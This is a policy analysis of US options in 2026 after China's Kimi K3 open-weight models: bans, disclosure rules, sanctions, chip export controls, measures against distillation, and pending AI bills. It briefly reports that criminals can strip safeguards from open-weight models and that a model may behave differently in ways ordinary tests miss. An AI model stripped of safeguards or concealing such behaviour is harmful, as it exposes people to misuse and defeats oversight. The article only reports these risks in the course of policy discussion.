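David Sacks, an investor who had been Trump's AI adviser and still co-chaired his council of science advisers, used K3 to argue against regulation. Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026) quotes his complaint of 17 July that America was "tying itself in knots", citing bans on new data centres and the push for federal agencies to approve models before release. "This is how you lose the AI race," he wrote. Sacks had made much the same case in June, when he warned against restricting access to the best American models, according to Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026).

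The dispute became personal over the following weekend. Sacks blamed "woke lobotomized models" and criticised Anthropic, according to *What will the White House do about China's new open weight AI* (Nusca, 2026). Emil Michael, an under secretary of defense, called Dean Ball of OpenAI a "supreme idiot" for disagreeing with Sacks. Sriram Krishnan, a former White House adviser, was milder and favoured leaving open models to the free market. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, said in *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?* (Chow, 2026), "I don't think anybody truly knows what's going on."

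On 22 July, Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, accused Moonshot of using banned Nvidia chips and distilling Anthropic's Fable model. ChinaTechNews' *Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (2026) quotes his claim that Moonshot had "acquired GB300-equipped servers" and used more GB300s in Thailand, probably for training. American rules bar the sale of Nvidia's GB300 to Chinese companies. Kratsios said that Moonshot had distilled Fable on a large scale and switched between methods of access to avoid detection. He accepted that some distillation is legitimate but objected to doing it covertly.

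Fable 5 had been on sale too briefly for K3 to have depended mainly on it. News reports of his post don't include evidence that would let an outsider check the accusation.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent also discussed sanctions that month. Gary Marcus's call for a congressional investigation had less effect. The House was already investigating American companies that use Chinese models, not AI spending. The investigation's chairmen announced on 31 July that they were continuing it, just after writing to the food delivery company DoorDash about its use of Kimi K2.6 (Tolomia, 2026, *House lawmakers are pressing DoorDash to explain its use*).

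Industry mostly lobbied against restrictions. Twenty-five companies did so in an open letter that Jensen Huang shared, and start-ups separately warned against a ban. Many of these companies have money at stake. The legal technology company Harvey, for example, built its Tenet model by training Kimi K3 further on legal data, according to Benzinga's *David Sacks Says Restricting Open Models Won’t Stop China* (2026). Harvey could have lost that work if K3 had been banned.

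In early December there was still no general ban, so the companies have so far got what they asked for. It is hard to say how much the letter contributed, because the truce with Beijing was also a reason for restraint.

### What each option could do about downloaded copies

Most of Washington's options target companies, contracts or chips, but K3.1 Pro has been available as files since 4 November, and nobody has a complete list of who has them.

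| Option | Main legal tool | Effect on copies already downloaded |
|---|---|---|
| General ban | Commerce Department powers over foreign technology, or a new law | Could make running them illegal |
| Ban for federal contractors and sensitive infrastructure | Procurement rules and sector regulation | Those organisations would have to stop using them |
| Compulsory disclosure | A new federal rule | Would reveal some of them |
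| Treasury sanctions | Blocking of assets and dealings | Would mainly stop contracts with Moonshot |
| Entity List | Export licences | None |
| Tighter chip controls | Export licences | None |
| Action against distillation | Contracts, sanctions or a new law | None |
| Support for American open-weight models | Federal spending and purchasing | None, unless users choose to switch |
| Looser rules at home | Changes to federal policy | None |

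### A ban

The Commerce Department could base a ban on a 2019 executive order that lets it prohibit dealings in information technology from countries the government classes as foreign adversaries, including China. In June 2024 the department used this power to stop the Russian company Kaspersky from selling antivirus software in the United States. Existing customers could legally keep the software, but Kaspersky had to stop updating it, and antivirus software soon becomes useless without updates.

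A language model doesn't need updates to keep working. The same kind of order against Moonshot would close its paid service to Americans but leave downloaded copies of K3.1 Pro as useful as before. To go further, the department would have to forbid people from running the weights. Large companies and hosting firms would probably obey, because they have auditors and a lot to lose. A small company running the model on rented machines would be much harder to catch.

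Such an order might not survive in court. The emergency powers law behind it doesn't let the president restrict informational materials, and in 2020 federal judges relied partly on that exception when they blocked Trump's first attempt to ban TikTok. A judge might well decide that the exception also covers freely published model weights. Congress could avoid the problem by passing a law, as it did for TikTok in 2024. The Supreme Court upheld that law in January 2025.

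Few people in Washington seem to be asking for a complete ban. In July, Axios reported that officials preferred a mix of regulatory pressure, limits on government purchasing and security warnings, according to ChinaTechNews' *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026).

Critics usually object that a ban would apply only to Americans. The July commentary *Panic over Moonshot’s Kimi K3 is a sputnik moment for ‘open’ AI* argued that developers elsewhere would keep using Chinese models, putting American researchers at a disadvantage, and that attackers abroad would keep using them too. It also warned that a crackdown could undo progress in talks with Beijing on AI safety.

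The chairmen's own report, published by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026), describes break-ins at several large South Korean banks and other financial institutions in September and October, in which the attacker reportedly used a Chinese hacking tool with a DeepSeek model. The break-ins are evidence that open-weight models can help criminals, but an American ban would hardly have prevented them.

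The chairmen, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, want something narrower. Their 12 recommendations include barring Chinese models from federal contract work and from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure (Smalley, 2026, *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*). The rule for contractors would be the easiest to enforce, because the government can cancel their contracts.

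Someone would still have to define what counts as a Chinese model. Cursor's Composer 2, which the company built on Kimi K2.5, is a hard case. If it counts, a contractor could break the rule by letting its programmers use an American code editor. If it doesn't, a company could get around the rule by training a Chinese model further and renaming it.

### Disclosure

The administration's latest idea is milder and would require American companies to announce on their websites that they use Chinese models. Three people told Reuters that the aim was to discourage use of the models without new restrictions that might anger industry or Beijing, according to AsiaOne's *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026). The Treasury and Kratsios's office had discussed the idea. A longer version of the story, ChinaTechNews' *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms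 to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026), calls it a "name and shame" campaign and adds that it was unclear whether it was gaining support.

The House investigation shows why officials don't already know who uses these models. Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen on servers in the United States, where they handle about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). DoorDash had deployed 25 families of Chinese models that each cost at least $5,000 to run. Neither company had paid or signed a contract with a Chinese developer, so the government had no transactions to notice.

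A company can post an accurate notice on its website only if it knows which models its software uses. A firm that buys a customer service program may not know which model the seller used. The chairmen therefore recommend an AI bill of materials, a list of the models inside a product and where they came from. An auditor who has the weights of a product's model can partly check such a list by comparing them with those of known models, which a customer who receives only answers can't do. Further training usually changes each weight only a little, so a modified copy of Kimi stays recognisably close to the original.

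Garbarino and Moolenaar compare Chinese models with Huawei's telecoms equipment. A House committee warned about Huawei in 2012, but small carriers kept buying because the equipment was cheap and worked, and Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace it. The chairmen think AI could be worse, because a model can be copied, renamed and built into other products.

The chairmen are right that models are harder to trace than equipment on telecoms masts, but their evidence suggests that models are much easier to replace. In the difficult case, DoorDash estimated that removing one embedded model could take six months. The chairmen also accept that running a model in the United States substantially reduces the risk of sending user data to China. Their warning that a model's behaviour can differ in ways that ordinary tests miss is stronger, because that risk remains wherever the model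 runs. A list of who uses which model would be useful if somebody later found such a fault.

### Sanctions on Chinese developers

The Commerce Department's Entity List requires a licence for exports of American technology to a listed company, but it doesn't forbid Americans to use that company's products. In July, ChinaTechNews reported that the department had considered adding several Chinese AI labs in 2025, and wrongly said that this would effectively block American access to their technology. Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, was already on the list when it published GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3, and Americans could download both.

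Treasury sanctions are much more severe. They freeze a company's American assets and forbid Americans to do business with it. Moonshot would lose its paying American customers and probably have trouble with its planned Hong Kong listing, since international banks avoid sanctioned companies. Large American hosts could no longer legally sign the agreement that K3's licence requires. A company that runs the weights for its own staff might be able to continue doing so, though many lawyers would advise against it.

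In either case the government would punish Moonshot for past conduct and try to limit its future income. Sanctions could even make open release more attractive, because a company that can't sell to Americans loses less revenue by giving them the weights for free.

The main argument against sanctions is that they could anger Beijing. The administration chose to consider website notices partly to avoid angering Beijing in November, so it was unlikely to be close to freezing Moonshot's assets. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) found that by mid-October, after two months of speculation, the government had not put any Chinese open-weight developer on the Entity List over distillation.

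### Tighter chip controls

Chips are the one area where the government has clearly tightened its rules since July. The existing ban on selling advanced chips to China let Chinese companies rent them abroad. Representative Michael Lawler, a New York Republican, told Congress that "physical export controls" did not apply to remote access, and the House passed his bill to extend the controls to it.

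Kratsios's accusation is therefore stronger if Moonshot acquired GB300 servers, because the rules forbid it from receiving that hardware. If Moonshot only rented GB300s in Thailand, it was less clear at the time whether it had broken the rules, regardless of Kratsios's view.

The November rule took effect immediately. Tang reports that foreign data centres serving companies from China and several other countries now have to identify their end users. The rule also adds licensing requirements for chip sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the department sees a higher risk that chips end up with someone other than the stated buyer.

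Thailand's place on the list fits Kratsios's claim, but the immediate pressure came from events at Nvidia. Huang had resigned as chief executive the week before, following scrutiny of his ties to a Chinese executive who used to lead Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China. In the House Select Committee on China's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), Moolenaar welcomed the rule as an important step that would help protect America's lead.

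K3.1 Pro was finished before the rule took effect, but the rule could make Moonshot's larger next model slower or more expensive to train. Its effect depends on data centre operators telling the truth about their customers. A Chinese lab could also avoid the rule by renting through a company registered elsewhere, or in a country the rule doesn't cover. The extra licences also burden Nvidia and its foreign customers, including those with no connection to China. Senators have proposed further measures, including a bill to let Congress review licences for selling advanced chips to China.

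### Action against distillation

American developers forbid distilling their models in their terms of service, but suing a company in Beijing over accounts opened under false names is rarely worth the trouble. So far, developers have relied mostly on technical defences. Zhou describes new ones that Anthropic introduced in October, including one that makes it harder to extract the model's reasoning by stopping users from altering a conversation's history.

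Representative Bill Huizenga's Deterring American AI Model Theft Act would have the government punish foreign organisations that extract capabilities from American models, according to PixelMind AI's *Congress Pushes to Sanction Chinese Firms Stealing American AI Models*. The two House chairmen support the same general approach, and their report includes the heading "Impose Costs on Illicit Extraction". As of mid-October, the executive branch had no comprehensive policy.

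Proof would be difficult because a developer's records don't show what a customer did with the answers, and legitimate customers also send millions of requests. With a low standard of proof, the government could punish companies that did nothing wrong, but few cases will succeed under a high one.

The chairmen also claim that American companies help supply the data that trains Chinese models, though this has received less attention. If the claim is true, Congress could regulate that trade more easily than distillation, because the sellers are in the United States and keep financial records.

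### Support for American open-weight models

On 20 November, hours after Trump returned from China, Garbarino and Moolenaar asked him to help American companies compete by giving developers of open-weight models access to federal computing resources and directing agencies to use their products. *US Republicans urge Donald Trump to boost AI to counter China models*, a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post, adds that the three most popular models on OpenRouter in October were all Chinese.

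This option most directly addresses why companies choose Chinese models. Mark Montgomery of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a think tank, told Smalley that companies will always ignore security for a lower initial cost. If he is right, a warning won't change much, but a cheaper American model could. The option also needs little new legislation, since agencies can buy what they like within their budgets.

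Amazon released Ergo eleven days after the chairmen's appeal, so federal help may be less necessary than they thought. But Ergo is weaker than K3.1 Pro at most agent tasks, and Amazon can afford to give away a model that a smaller company would have to sell.

The policy also conflicts with worries about hacking. An American open-weight model good enough to replace K3.1 Pro would be just as easy for criminals to download and strip of its safeguards. Companies that sell closed models have a commercial objection, because the government would be subsidising their competitors.

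### Looser rules and the bills in Congress

Sacks wanted the government to stop interfering, except through "targeted" measures against specific risks. The administration could do much of this without Congress. It could abandon the framework for early access to new models and promise not to repeat the June order against Fable 5. State and local limits on data centres would be harder to remove, because Washington would probably need a new law to override them.

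Looser federal rules would change less than Sacks implied, because the companies themselves had chosen most of the limits in force when K3.1 Pro came out.

Congress, by contrast, has been considering proposals to regulate AI models. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* describes three, none of which had become law as of 4 December. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models.

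- Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards.
- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for harm to others from their models' unintended actions. It would also let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow.

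In June, Anthropic had similarly proposed letting the government block frontier models that fail independent safety tests. Axios read Sacks's July post as a possible reply, since a Chinese developer would never have to pass such a test.

Supporters of the bills could answer that K3 and K3.1 Pro both came out before any of these rules existed, so they can't have caused China's progress. Supporters could add that a regulator might also stop American hosts from offering a dangerous Chinese model, if the final law covers foreign developers. But Sacks was mainly worried about the future, which neither answer addresses.

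A required approval could easily erase much of American companies' lead in the market. K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind the closed model it matched, so a month-long review would use up nearly half of a lead that size. The developer could keep improving its models during the review, so its research lead might not shrink at all. A legal limit on capability growth, however, would slow the research itself while Moonshot carried on. Sacks's objection is therefore much stronger against that part of the SAFE AI Act than against Trahan's bill.

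Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take 18 months to start. Moonshot took 99 days to get from K3 to K3.1 Pro, and at that pace it could release five more updates before those measures applied. Congress also has very little time left this year, because any bill that hasn't passed both chambers by 3 January 2027 lapses, including those from Lawler and Huizenga. Sponsors would then have to start again in the new Congress.
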